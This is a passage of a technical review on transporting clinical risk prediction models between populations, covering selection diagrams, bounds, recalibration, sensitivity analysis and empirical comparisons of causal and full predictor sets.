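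### Bounds on the risk

When the data are consistent with many values of the target risk, a team can report the lowest and highest values. Suppose 20% of the practice's statin users have kidney failure, which the model does not use as a predictor and which no hospital patient had. The other 80% have a risk of 20.4%, so they contribute 0.8 × 20.4 = 16.3 percentage points to the overall risk for statin users. The risk for those with kidney failure could be anything from 0% to 100%, so they add between 0 and 20 percentage points. The overall risk is therefore between 16.3% and 36.3%.

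Data from more hospital patients of the same kind would not narrow this range, but clinical knowledge could. If the doctors are confident that the risk with kidney failure is between 10% and 50%, the overall range shrinks to between 18.3% and 26.3%. Even the wider range is enough for a decision if the practice treats patients whose risk exceeds 10%, because both ends are above that threshold. If the threshold were 20%, neither range would be enough, because both include risks above and below it.

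Bounds are harder to calculate when the problem is a changed mechanism. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a general method for finding a model's worst possible error in the target, given the source data and a selection diagram. If a yes-or-no outcome has one yes-or-no cause, people fall into four types: those who have the outcome regardless of the cause, those who never have it, those who have it only with the cause, and those who have it only without the cause. Unrecorded influences on the outcome matter only through how common each type is. Where the target shares a mechanism with a source, each type must be as common in the target as in that source. Elsewhere the frequencies can take any value. The method then searches for the frequencies that make the model's error as large as possible. For larger problems, it uses neural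 networks to represent the unknown mechanisms.

In one simulation, a model was wrong for about 11% of people in one source and 6% in another. The first source shared the outcome's mechanism with the target and the second shared the predictor's, so the model's error in the target was guaranteed to be at most 18%.

Another simulation had ten causes of the outcome, one unstable predictor and one effect of the outcome whose mechanism was stable.

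| Predictors | Error in the two sources | Worst error in the target |
|---|---|---|
| The causes and the unstable predictor | 1% and 4% | 90% |
| The causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% |
| The stable effect only | 3% and 5% | 5% |

The model that performed best in the source data had by far the worst guarantee. The model that used only causes was safe but much less accurate than the one that used the stable effect, which counts against a general rule of predicting only from causes.

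Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested image classifiers that decide whether a handwritten digit is five or more. The digits' colours matched the answer 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, but could have any relation to it in the target. Standard training had a worst-case error of 95%, and two methods designed for robustness had 90% and 65%. The researchers' method alternates between finding the worst target for the current classifier and retraining on all the bad targets found so far. Its worst-case error was 25%, the same as that of a classifier trained on images without colour. The researchers point out that the comparison is uneven because only their method had access to the diagram.

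Their two medical examples use simulated patients. In the first, about lung cancer, the upper bound on mean squared error was about 0.4 for every model. Predicting a 50% risk for everyone guarantees an error of 0.25, so a bound can be correct but useless. The method also assumes that every combination of values occurs in every population, so it would not cover the patients with kidney failure.

Jalaldoust and colleagues let a changed mechanism take any form, which is one reason their bounds can be wide. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, instead limit how much it can change. Causal abstraction is a theory of maps between causal models, often between a detailed model and a coarser one. Here both models have the same variables and graph, and differ only in known mechanisms. The method learns a single map from the source model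 to the target model and converts the map's remaining error into an interval for each effect of interest. It can do this even with no target data.

The analyst has to specify how large the shift might be, and the interval is reliable only if the real shift is no larger. In tests on synthetic data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true effect when the analyst allowed for a large enough shift. The intervals were several times narrower when the analyst also specified the expected direction of the shift. Felekis and colleagues developed the algorithm for linear models and for the effects of interventions, so a team could not yet apply it directly to a clinical risk model.

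### Combining several sources

In the earlier example with two sources, one population supplied what the other lacked. *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) provides an algorithm that finds a formula for a treatment effect by combining several sources, whenever such a formula exists.

The same approach works for predictions. Suppose the general practice has no usable records of prior disease, but a neighbouring practice has similar patients and prescribes statins in the same way. In the neighbour's records, 60% of statin users have prior disease, and in the hospital's, the risk is 30% with prior disease and 6% without it. Combining these figures gives the correct risk of 20.4% for statin users, which neither source could have provided alone. The team needs a separate selection diagram for each source and has to justify each selection node it leaves out.

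Pooling records without such diagrams is easier but less reliable. In a study described by Ploddi and colleagues, Reps and colleagues fitted a model to each of five American healthcare databases, then combined four models at a time and tested the combination on the fifth database. Combining the models improved discrimination on the new database, but calibration was still poor. A pooled model may therefore rank patients well but still need local outcome data to estimate their risks accurately.

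### Updating the model with target outcomes

If outcome data are available from the target population, the team can recalibrate the model. The smallest correction is to reset the intercept. A team that knows only the outcome's prevalence in the target population, perhaps from a disease registry, can do this by multiplying the predicted odds by a constant, as in the earlier correction for a diagnostic test.

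In the running example, 14.9% of patients in the practice have an event. Resetting the intercept of the hospital's model makes the average prediction correct, but gives risks of 16.8% for statin users and 13.6% for non-users, when the true risks are 20.4% and 11.2%. Resetting the slope as well would correct both figures, but only because this model makes just two different predictions. With many predictors, a new intercept and slope cannot repair every error in the coefficients.

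Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025) show in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* that the prevalence correction is exact only if, for each predictor value, the ratio of its frequency among people with the outcome to its frequency among people without it stays the same. For a yes-or-no marker, this means that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, as they did in the diagnostic example, but there is less reason to expect that in prognosis.

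They examine the assumption with a simple model of Alzheimer's disease. A person develops the disease if they have the causes that every case requires and also have either the gene variant APOE ε4 or some alternative causes. In the source, 25% of people carry the variant, 30% have the required causes and 15% have the alternative causes, all independently. The risk is therefore 30% for carriers and 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5% for non-carriers. In the target, the three frequencies are 30%, 40% and 20%, and the overall frequency of the disease is 17.6%, compared with 10.9% in the source.

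| Method | Risk for carriers | Risk for non-carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Source risks, unchanged | 30.0% | 4.5% |
| Prevalence correction | 42.9% | 7.6% |
| Proportional odds | 38.2% | 7.7% |
| True risk in the target | 40.0% | 8.0% |

The prevalence correction removes most of the error here because sensitivity (69.0% to 68.2%) and specificity (80.4% to 78.2%) happen to change little. Sensitivity would stay exactly constant only if the alternative causes became more common in step with the odds of carrying the variant. Sadatsafavi and colleagues doubt that any easily explained biological mechanism would produce such a match.

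Their own proposal, proportional odds, assumes that the odds of all three groups of causes rise by the same factor. It did best in their simulations when the causes changed together. When only the frequency of the marker changed, the source risks were already correct and any adjustment made them worse. No method was best in every scenario. These results are for a single yes-or-no marker and a prevalence known exactly. Nobody has yet tested proportional odds on real populations.

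Estimating the prevalence from a small local sample adds error. In a sample of 200 practice patients, about 30 would have an event, and the 95% interval for the average risk would run from about 10% to 20%. With several thousand patients, the practice could re-estimate the coefficients or fit a new model, and would no longer need to transport the hospital's model.

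## Checking the diagram against data

A selection diagram is based on judgement, but patient records can contradict some of its assumptions. Which assumptions a team can test depends on the records it has.

| Records available | What the team can test | What stays untestable |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | Conditional independences that the graph implies | All the selection nodes, and the direction of many arrows |
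| Source, and target without outcomes | Whether the predictors and covariates arise in the same way in both populations, and much of positivity | Whether the outcome's mechanism is the same |
| Source, and target with outcomes | Whether the outcome still depends on the population, given the predictors and extra covariates | Why it does, if it does, and whether the answer will hold next year |

### Source data alone

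A missing arrow often implies that two variables are independent given certain others. Pearl and Bareinboim count these conditional independences among a causal model's testable implications, and a researcher can find them by d-separation. In the earlier malaria example, age affects malaria only through travel, so adult and child travellers should have malaria equally often. If 14% of the child travellers and 8% of the adult travellers had it, the graph would be missing an arrow or a common cause.

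The diagram in the running example can't be tested this way. Arrows connect every pair among prior disease, statin use and the event, so the diagram fits any hospital records. A diagram that added an unrecorded common cause of statin use and the event would fit them equally well, but that cause could make the prediction impossible to transport.

Source data contain only one population, so they cannot test a selection node. But they can show that a model relies on something likely to differ elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues describe a deep-learning model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, pain and other characteristics, the c-statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital variables, such as the scanner and order priority, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. A selection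 diagram for that model would need to include the scanner and order priority.

### Target records without outcomes

Half of the hospital's patients take a statin, compared with 40% of the practice's. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) distinguishes two possible explanations for such a difference, a change in the variable's causes or a change in its own mechanism.

Hospital doctors prescribe statins to 67% of patients with prior disease and 25% of those without. If GPs prescribed at the same rates, 37.5% of the practice's patients would take a statin, a lower share than in the hospital because fewer of them have prior disease. The actual share is 40%, and the difference comes from prescribing. GPs give statins to 80% of patients with prior disease, compared with 67% in the hospital. With 2,000 records from each place, that gap is about six standard errors, so the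 records support selection nodes on both statin use and prior disease.

None of these checks can test whether the team was right to leave out the selection node on the event. Steingrimsson and colleagues write that the assumption that the outcome is independent of the population, given the covariates, is untestable without target outcomes. They call it "uncertain, and even controversial" in many applications. For hospitals that record outcomes for only some patients, *Beyond the Training Distribution* adds a second untestable assumption, that patients without a recorded outcome have the same risk as similar patients with one.

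### A failure that only outcomes can reveal

Suppose the practice's follow-up care is better than the hospital's and cuts every patient's risk by a quarter. The team's diagram is then missing a selection node on the event.

The better care does not change the result of any check available before follow-up. The practice's patient mix and prescribing are the same, the hospital's model fits the hospital's data equally well, and regression and weighting still agree. The transported model predicts events in 14.9% of the practice's patients, but 11.2% have one. It predicts a risk of 20.4% for statin users, whose true risk is 15.3%, and 11.2% for non-users, whose true risk is 8.4%. Even with outcome data, a team that checked only the AUC would miss the problem, because the AUC falls only from 0.59 to 0.58.

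A small follow-up study would probably miss the 3.7-point gap too. If the model were right, the event frequency among 100 patients would have a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. The gap is about one standard error, so a conventional significance test would detect it only about 12% of the time. With 500 patients, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors, and the test would detect it about 65% of the time. The practice would need to follow about 670 patients for an 80% chance of detecting it.

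Transport therefore lets a practice make predictions before it has any outcomes. The practice still needs to collect outcomes afterwards, but from fewer patients than it would need to re-estimate the model's coefficients, which may take several thousand. Several hundred are enough to check the average risk. A full validation should include at least 100 events as a rule of thumb, which means following about 900 patients when the outcome frequency is 11.2%. A reassuring result from 100 patients is only weak support for the diagram.

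EuroSCORE's overestimates were probably a failure of this kind. Van Calster and colleagues point out that using a model can itself cause such a failure. If doctors use its predictions to treat high-risk patients effectively, they prevent some of the predicted events, and the model then appears to overestimate risk.

Once the practice has outcomes, the team can test the assumption that no selection node points to the event. It pools the two sets of records and fits a model that predicts the event from statin use, prior disease and an indicator for the practice. If the diagram is right, the indicator makes no difference, alone or in interaction with the other variables. The test is fair only if the practice follows up all kinds of patients, including those who seem well.

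### Searching for an admissible set without a graph

With outcomes from the target, researchers can also look for suitable covariates without drawing a diagram. The Bayesian method of Lelova and colleagues does this for treatment effects, by comparing a randomised trial from the source with ordinary patient records from the target. Both must contain the same treatment, outcome and covariates. A set of covariates Z that is S-admissible and also controls confounding satisfies

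P(y|do(x),z) = P\*(y|x,z),

where the left side comes from the trial and the right side from the target's records.

The method starts by giving each candidate set a 50% chance of qualifying, then updates that chance according to how well the target's records predict the trial's outcomes. Suppose thousands of target records show a 20% risk for treated patients with a certain profile, and the trial contains 50 such patients. If the set qualifies, about 10 of them should have the outcome. If it doesn't, the method treats every possible risk in the trial as equally likely beforehand. A result of 10 out of 50 is about seven times as probable if the set qualifies as if it doesn't, so the chance that it qualifies rises to 88%. A result of 20 would lower the chance to 3%. This example uses one profile, but the method combines the evidence from all of them.

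The researchers assume that confounding and the difference between the populations do not cancel out by chance, that every combination of values can occur, and that the variables are independent only where the graph implies it.

In simulations with 5,000 target records and 50 to 300 trial participants, the method reliably distinguished the one valid set from three invalid ones. It was much less reliable at detecting when no valid set existed. Lelova and colleagues tested this in a ten-variable simulation by hiding the two covariates that differed between the populations. The method correctly found no valid set in 2 of 20 runs with 300 trial participants, 9 of 20 with 1,000 and 5 of 20 with 2,000. In the other runs it returned an estimate, although its predictions were about as accurate as the best alternative's.

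The problem with small subgroups persisted with more data. In the altered email experiment, the two populations differed for 15% of customers. With 5,000 trial participants and 15,000 target records, the method rejected the full set of covariates in only 14 of 20 runs. Another test, designed for small subgroups, rejected it in all 20.

The comparison behind such methods tests two assumptions jointly, so a failed test doesn't show which one is false. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) explains that transportability and the absence of confounding are each untestable alone, but together have a consequence that data can contradict. A prediction needs no assumption about confounding, so the team can simply compare P(y|x,n) in the hospital with P\*(y|x,n) in the practice, though this still requires outcomes from the practice.

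### Sensitivity analysis for a doubtful node

A team without target outcomes can calculate how much a missing selection node on the event would matter. Steingrimsson and colleagues use a fixed odds factor to study a model's accuracy, and the same method works equally well for the predictions. In the running example, the team multiplies the odds in each of the four strata by the factor, then averages over prior disease as before.

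| Odds factor | Statin users | Non-users | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| 0.7 | 15.6% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| 1 (no missing node) | 20.4% | 11.2% | 14.9% |
| 1.5 | 27.0% | 15.4% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 32.2% | 19.0% | 24.3% |

Suppose the practice offers a heart check to anyone whose risk exceeds 10%. Statin users stay above this threshold throughout the table, so the doubtful node does not affect the decision for them. Non-users drop below it at a factor of about 0.87, so a fairly small difference can change the decision for them.

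The team then has to judge which factors are plausible, and can start from a particular cause that the diagram may have missed. If that cause is smoking, which doubled the risk in the earlier figures and was less common in the practice, the risk for non-users of statins falls to 10.3% and they still get the heart check. If it is the stronger cause, which multiplied the risk by five, their risk falls to 9.2% and they do not get the check.

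Earlier validations of similar models are another guide. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model of in-hospital deaths from COVID-19 that was tested in 24 cohorts. The average ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.65, with a 95% prediction interval for a new cohort of 0.23 to 1.89. Extra covariates might explain some of that variation, so this range may be too wide for a transported model.

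Steingrimsson and colleagues set their range from the overall frequency of the outcome. Their example is a model that predicts death within ten years among patients who had coronary artery surgery. They fitted it to patients who had declined to join a trial, then estimated its accuracy in 337 trial participants using their covariates but not their outcomes. Of the patients outside the trial, 18.6% died, so the researchers considered frequencies from half to twice that figure. These frequencies corresponded to odds factors from about 0.4 to 3.5 and estimated Brier scores from 0.11 to 0.27.

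If a registry supplies the actual frequency, the team can solve for the factor, as *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) does. In the follow-up care example, a known frequency of 11.2% gives a factor of 0.7. The resulting risks of 15.6% and 8.3% are close to the true 15.3% and 8.4%. But the team cannot tell from one number whether the factor is the same for everyone. If only statin users received better care, and the overall frequency were still 11.2%, the true risks would be 11.1% for users and 11.2% for non-users.

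Outcomes measured early can reduce the guesswork about changes in a later outcome. Lee, Jeon and Yang (2026), in *Bridge-Anchored Partial Identification of a Target Mean under Outcome-Model Drift*, wanted to estimate the average kindergarten mathematics score of children in an early education programme. Researchers had followed an earlier cohort into kindergarten but not a later one. Both cohorts had test scores from the end of preschool, which the paper calls bridge outcomes. If children with the same characteristics score differently on these tests in the two cohorts, the difference reveals part of the change in kindergarten scores.

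The analyst has to judge how large the rest of the change could be, and the method gives a range of answers based on that limit. The range is narrower when the bridge outcomes explain more of the final outcome, but a larger sample cannot eliminate it. Even when several bridge outcomes agree, the final outcome may not change with them. For a ten-year cardiovascular model, events in the first year could serve as the bridge. The method estimates a population average, so a team would have to adapt it to predict individual risks.

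### Locating the mechanism that changed

When a check against outcome data fails, the pattern of errors can suggest why. A calibration plot shows observed frequencies against predicted risks, and a well-calibrated model follows the diagonal. Riley and colleagues recommend examining calibration in important subgroups as well as overall, mainly to check fairness. For a transported model, the most informative subgroups are those defined by variables in the selection diagram, including covariates that the finished model does not use.

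The next table compares three ways in which better care could lower the practice's overall frequency of events from 14.9% to 11.2%.

| Profile | Predicted | Better care for everyone | Only for patients with prior disease | Only for statin users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statin, prior disease | 30% | 22.5% | 18.4% | 16.3% |
| Statin, no prior disease | 6% | 4.5% | 6% | 3.3% |
| No statin, prior disease | 40% | 30% | 24.5% | 40% |
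| No statin, no prior disease | 8% | 6% | 8% | 8% |

If all four stratum risks are correct but the finished model is still miscalibrated, the event's mechanism has not changed and the error must be in the weights P\*(n|x). The team may have taken them from the wrong group of patients.

Different causes can produce the same pattern of risks. Suppose care is no better, but the practice records prior disease so freely that only 52% of patients with the entry have the condition as the hospital defines it. The observed risks would then exactly match the column for better care of patients with prior disease. Someone would have to read a sample of the records to tell the two explanations apart.

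Checking subgroups also requires more patients than an overall check. Of 500 patients followed, 150 would have prior disease. About 36 of those 150 would have an event if everyone received better care, and about 29 would if only patients with prior disease did. That difference is little more than one standard error. With 2,000 patients, it would be about 2.5 standard errors.

Several recent methods divide a loss of performance among the mechanisms that changed. One approach uses Shapley values. The analyst starts with the source population, replaces its mechanisms one at a time with those of the target, and records how much the error grows at each step. Each mechanism's share depends on the order of replacement, so the analyst averages over all possible orders.

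In the practice with better care for everyone, the hospital's original model predicts events in 22.6% of patients, which is 11.4 percentage points too high. Better care accounts for 5.8 of those points if it is the first of the three changes to be made and 3.7 if it is the last. Averaged over all possible orders, better care accounts for 4.7 points, the lower frequency of prior disease for 6.0, and the difference in prescribing for 0.7.

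Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, applied Shapley values to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. Their data came from 53 patients at four centres, with lesions outlined by seven experts. They measured performance by the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's.

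| Test | Loss attributed to outlining | Loss attributed to scanning |
|---|---|---|
| New expert | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| New centre | 2.6% | 6.5% |

The larger share was where the researchers expected it, but the results varied so much that all four standard deviations exceeded their averages. The method needs a known causal graph and expert outlines from the new setting. Gordaliza and colleagues have not yet tested it on synthetic data where the true shares are known.

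*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that does not need a detailed graph. SHIFT first tests whether the model has become less accurate in any sizeable subgroup because of a change in P(x) or in P(y|x). It then tests whether a change involving only a few variables could explain the loss.

They applied SHIFT to a model that predicts unplanned readmission. They had trained the model at an academic hospital and moved it to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 42% of the new patients. For both kinds of change, the leading candidate cause was the number of emergency department visits. The two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, the drop in accuracy due to the change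 in P(x) was no longer significant.

SHIFT needs outcomes from the target. It also keeps a variable as a suspect whenever the data fail to rule it out, so a small dataset can leave many suspects. Its power can be modest. In one simulation with 8,000 records from each population, a change in P(y|x) affected a small subgroup, and SHIFT detected it in 56% of runs.

In the readmission case, the data processing changed, but the patients and their care did not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that methods should explicitly distinguish these two kinds of change, and suggests using the logs that data systems already keep of how they produce each variable.

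### What reporting and validation guidance asks

TRIPOD is a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, and PROBAST is a tool for judging their risk of bias. Both now have versions that cover machine learning, TRIPOD+AI (2024) and PROBAST+AI (2025). The TRIPOD+AI checklist includes reporting how the evaluation data differ from the development data in setting, eligibility criteria, predictors and outcome. PROBAST+AI is used to assess a model's development and evaluation separately, and to judge whether the participants, predictors and outcome suit the intended use. Neither requires a causal diagram, but the differences listed in TRIPOD+AI are a good starting point for choosing selection nodes.

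Riley and colleagues recommend externally validating a model on a dataset that represents the population and setting in which doctors will use it, with predictors and outcomes measured as they are in practice there. To judge whether a dataset is suitable, they suggest using the original PROBAST questions, which include whether researchers defined the predictors and outcome in the same way for all participants and whether every predictor is available when doctors need the prediction. They also recommend presenting a calibration plot with a smoothed curve, which many studies omit, and assessing whether the model would improve decisions. Van Calster and colleagues advise validating a model locally before a hospital or practice adopts it, and monitoring it afterwards.

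According to Riley and colleagues, a validation dataset must contain at least the model's predictors and the outcome. Validating a transported model also requires the extra covariates. If the practice recorded only statin use and events, it could find out that the predictions were too high, but not whether the error was confined to patients with prior disease.

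## Whether causal knowledge has improved transport in practice

A follow-up study in one practice can show whether one model transported. To find out whether causal knowledge generally helps, researchers have to build models with and without it and compare them in several target populations. Some have done this with simulated patients, for whom they specified the causal graph themselves, and others with real patients, for whom nobody knows the graph for certain. The evidence that causal knowledge helps is much clearer in the simulations than in the real data.

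### A simulation of cognitive impairment

In *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, Fehr and colleagues ran a four-step simulation based on 1,737 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which studied people aged 55 to 90 at more than 50 American and Canadian clinics. About 70% of the 1,737 had Alzheimer's disease or a milder cognitive impairment.

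1. The team drew a causal graph of 17 variables from the medical literature. They tested the independences it implied against the ADNI data and added 13 arrows.
2. They fitted equations to the ADNI data to estimate the strength of each arrow.
3. They used the equations to generate six groups of 10,000 people: one to fit the models, one to test them in the same population, and four to represent target populations.
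4. They fitted the models and compared their calibration and AUC across the groups. They repeated the last two steps 10,000 times.

Each target population differed from the source in one way. The mean age was 35 or 65 instead of 74, or 5% of people carried the gene variant APOE ε4 instead of 47%, or a different equation determined the level of tau protein.

The researchers used logistic regression, the lasso (a regression that shrinks some coefficients to zero), random forests and boosted trees. They tried each method with four sets of predictors: all 16 variables, the eight direct causes of impairment, its five direct effects, or only age, sex and APOE ε4. The causes included age, education and tau, and the effects included brain volumes and the score on a short mental test.

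They measured calibration error mainly as the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In the population with a mean age of 35, the error of logistic regression rose by 0.9 percentage points when the model used only the causes of the outcome as predictors, 3.1 points when it used all the variables, and 30 points when it used only the effects. When the equation for tau changed, the error did not rise for the model using only the causes, and it rose by 1.4 points for the model using all the variables.

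The advantage was much smaller under milder changes. When only the frequency of APOE ε4 changed, models using the causes did better than those using the effects by 0.8 points. At a mean age of 65, the models with all the variables stayed about as well calibrated as those with only the causes.

Discrimination followed a different pattern. The AUC of the logistic model based on effects rose by 0.03 in two of the target populations. In every population, including the source, models with all 16 variables had a higher AUC than models with only the causes.

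Calibration also depended on the type of model. Random forests and boosted trees were poorly calibrated even in the source, probably because the simulated relations were linear and these methods fit curves and thresholds. After tuning, a random forest based on effects lost slightly less calibration under the tau change than one based on causes, although the ranges of results overlapped.

The 30-point figure also comes from an implausible population. The fitted equations made older people slightly less likely to be impaired, other things being equal. This contradicts medical knowledge, and Fehr and colleagues suspect that ADNI's narrow age range is responsible. Because of this age effect, lowering the mean age to 35 reduced the frequency of impairment only from 70.0% to 68.3%, while the average mental test score rose from 27.3 to 29.6 out of 30. A model based on test scores and brain volumes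 would give such people low risks, even though two thirds of them counted as impaired.

The simulation did not test whether the graph was correct, because its equations generated all the simulated data. The predictors labelled as causes were true causes, no cause was missing, and the equation for impairment was the same in all the populations. Under these conditions, d-separation guarantees that the risk given the causes is the same in every population. The study shows how much worse other sets of predictors can perform when these conditions hold, but not how often the conditions hold for real patients.

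### Sixteen tasks with real data

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared causal and unrestricted models on 16 prediction tasks with real data. Eight tasks concern health, and the others include income, voting and unemployment. Each dataset contains groups that can serve as source and target. For example, the source and target are different racial groups in the diabetes task. In the task of predicting death in hospital, the target is patients insured by Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

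The researchers sorted the predictors using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a predictor causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A wider set of "arguably causal" predictors also included those whose effect on the outcome is only plausible and those that may both affect the outcome and be affected by it.

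| Health task | All predictors | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Hypertension | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Readmission to hospital | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Lead exposure in childhood | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Use of health care | 218 | 129 | 20 |

The four causal predictors of diabetes are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people often change what they eat after a diagnosis and may gain weight on insulin.

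Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for the main comparison, selected the best ones on source data and tested them on target data. In all 16 tasks, models that used every predictor had the highest accuracy in both source and target, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal predictors came next. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

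The causal models were also no more stable than the full models, except in predicting death in hospital, where they gave the more common outcome for every patient. In seven tasks, their accuracy fell significantly more between source and target than the full models' did.

Five tasks had predictors that were clearly effects of the outcome, such as heart disease and high cholesterol in the diabetes task. Models using only these predictors did no better than a constant prediction in the source, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the target. But adding these predictors to the causal ones improved target accuracy in all five tasks.

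In the eight tasks with enough source groups, none of five training methods designed to find causal or stable relations beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal predictors. Causal discovery algorithms usually found no causes of the outcome. One listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is plainly a result.

To check whether a few wrong labels could explain the findings, Nastl and Hardt removed or added single predictors and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. Hardly any subset did better than the full set. The exceptions were all in a task predicting whether pupils would solve a problem correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested, one of the clearest causes in the study, improved accuracy in new schools.

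### Whether this was a fair test

Accuracy is the share of patients a model classifies correctly, and it is a poor measure of whether risks have transported. In the running example, the hospital's original model and the correctly transported one both give every practice patient a risk below 50%, so at a 50% cut-off both predict no event for anyone and are right for 85.1% of patients. Yet the original model gives non-users of statins nearly twice their true risk. Nastl and Hardt found the same ranking with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without the outcome, but the two models would also score the same on this measure.

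The causal sets in the study were also not admissible. The safe starting set for transport contains every direct cause of the outcome, but Nastl and Hardt's strict set contains only the recorded causes about which there is little doubt. For diabetes, the strict set has four predictors and excludes obesity and diet, so many paths between racial group and diagnosis remain open.

Another problem with the hypertension task is that its target consists of people who are overweight or obese, while its source contains none. Excess weight raises blood pressure, so the task violates positivity for a direct cause of the outcome. No choice of predictors could fix that without further assumptions.

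*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, based on a re-examination of the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models: income, public health insurance and voting. Many predictors that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as race in the income task and age in the insurance task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most. For many non-causal predictors, the relation changed little or not at all. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or unrecorded causes had disturbed the relations.

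They add a simulation in which the outcome is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal predictor, r is a group of other predictors, and s is 1 in the source. If s is also 1 in the target, a model with all the predictors does better. If s changes to −1, the influence of r reverses and the model with x alone does better. The simulation shows that dropping unstable predictors can pay off. It does not show that causes are the stable ones, because r also enters the equation that generates y and so behaves like a second cause whose effect has changed.

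Machlanski and colleagues also fault the study for not checking that the causal predictors were stable before using them. But a developer without outcome data from the target could not make that check. If experts who consult the literature often pick unstable predictors, a clinical team drawing a selection diagram may do the same.

Nastl and Hardt say that real data of this kind are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions, but they do not claim to have refuted the theory. They point out that social scientists have never expected causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California. They also suggest that many of their populations may be reweighted versions of one another. If only the mix of people changes, the best classifier in one population is also the best in the others, and there is no reason to discard any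 predictor.

The size of the shift also matters. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal predictors had the best accuracy in the target only after a strong shift. In the cognitive impairment simulation, models using only causes were much better calibrated only in the population with a mean age of 35, and the full models always discriminated better. The two studies are compatible because the simulated advantage was in calibration, while the real tasks measured accuracy. The tests on real data still give developers strong evidence against keeping only the predictors that are most certainly causes.

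### Intensive care over time

In *Evaluation of Feature Selection Methods for Preserving Machine Learning Performance* (2023), Lemmon and colleagues tested how causal feature selection handles changes over time. They fitted models to intensive-care patients treated between 2008 and 2010 and tested them on patients treated up to 2019. Ploddi and colleagues describe the causal selection rule, which kept either the outcome's Markov blanket or only its direct causes and effects.

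A broad version of the causal selection performed as well as the full model in the original period and was better calibrated in later years, but only for predicting a long stay. Two non-causal selection methods kept between 3.7% and 12.6% of the predictors and did about as well as the full models in both periods. Refitting with recent outcomes was more reliable than causal selection. Once refitted to data from 2017 to 2019, the small models from the non-causal methods generally matched new models that used every predictor.

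Knowledge of how a hospital records its data may be more useful. Nastl and Hardt describe a study by Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its record system in 2008, models that used the raw entries performed much worse. Models that combined different entries for the same bodily quantity into clinical concepts held up surprisingly well. The researchers did not draw a selection diagram, but they relied on the kind of judgement that a selection diagram records, namely that the record system had changed but the patients' physiology had not.

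### Nine intensive-care databases

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test on records of about 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. The models predicted circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and later blood levels of lactate and creatinine.

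The researchers fitted a model to five of six core databases and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each had been the test database. They used three unusual databases only for testing: a Chinese children's hospital, a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infection, and a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records.

Anchor regression, which had the lowest average error in the earlier bicycle-rental test, adds a penalty to ordinary regression. With several databases, it minimizes

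Σ [sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × n × (average error)²],

where the outer sum runs over the databases and n is the number of observations in each. If γ is 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalizes a model that predicts too high on average in one hospital and too low in another, even if its errors cancel out overall.

The reasoning behind the penalty is causal. Vasopressor drugs should raise blood pressure in every hospital, but their association with death varies because doctors give them to the sickest patients and hospitals differ in how readily they do so. A model that relies heavily on such an association will tend to have different average errors in different hospitals. Londschien and colleagues also built a version for boosted trees, which lacks the linear method's theoretical guarantees.

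For creatinine, the boosted version reduced the squared error by about 1% in four databases and 3% in the children's hospital. For kidney injury, it improved the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well a model picks out patients with a rare outcome, by about 1% in some databases and 4% in the children's hospital. Other databases showed no improvement.

To put these small percentages in context, the team calculated how many local patients a hospital would need to fit its own model that performed equally well. Anchor regression roughly doubled that number for several databases.

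A hospital without outcome data could not rely on these gains, because they depend on the choice of γ. The researchers tried choosing γ by leaving out one core database at a time. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the three unusual databases, where the possible gains tended to be largest. For the two yes-or-no outcomes, the main measure depends only on how a model ranks patients, so the improvements do not show that the predicted risks were accurate.

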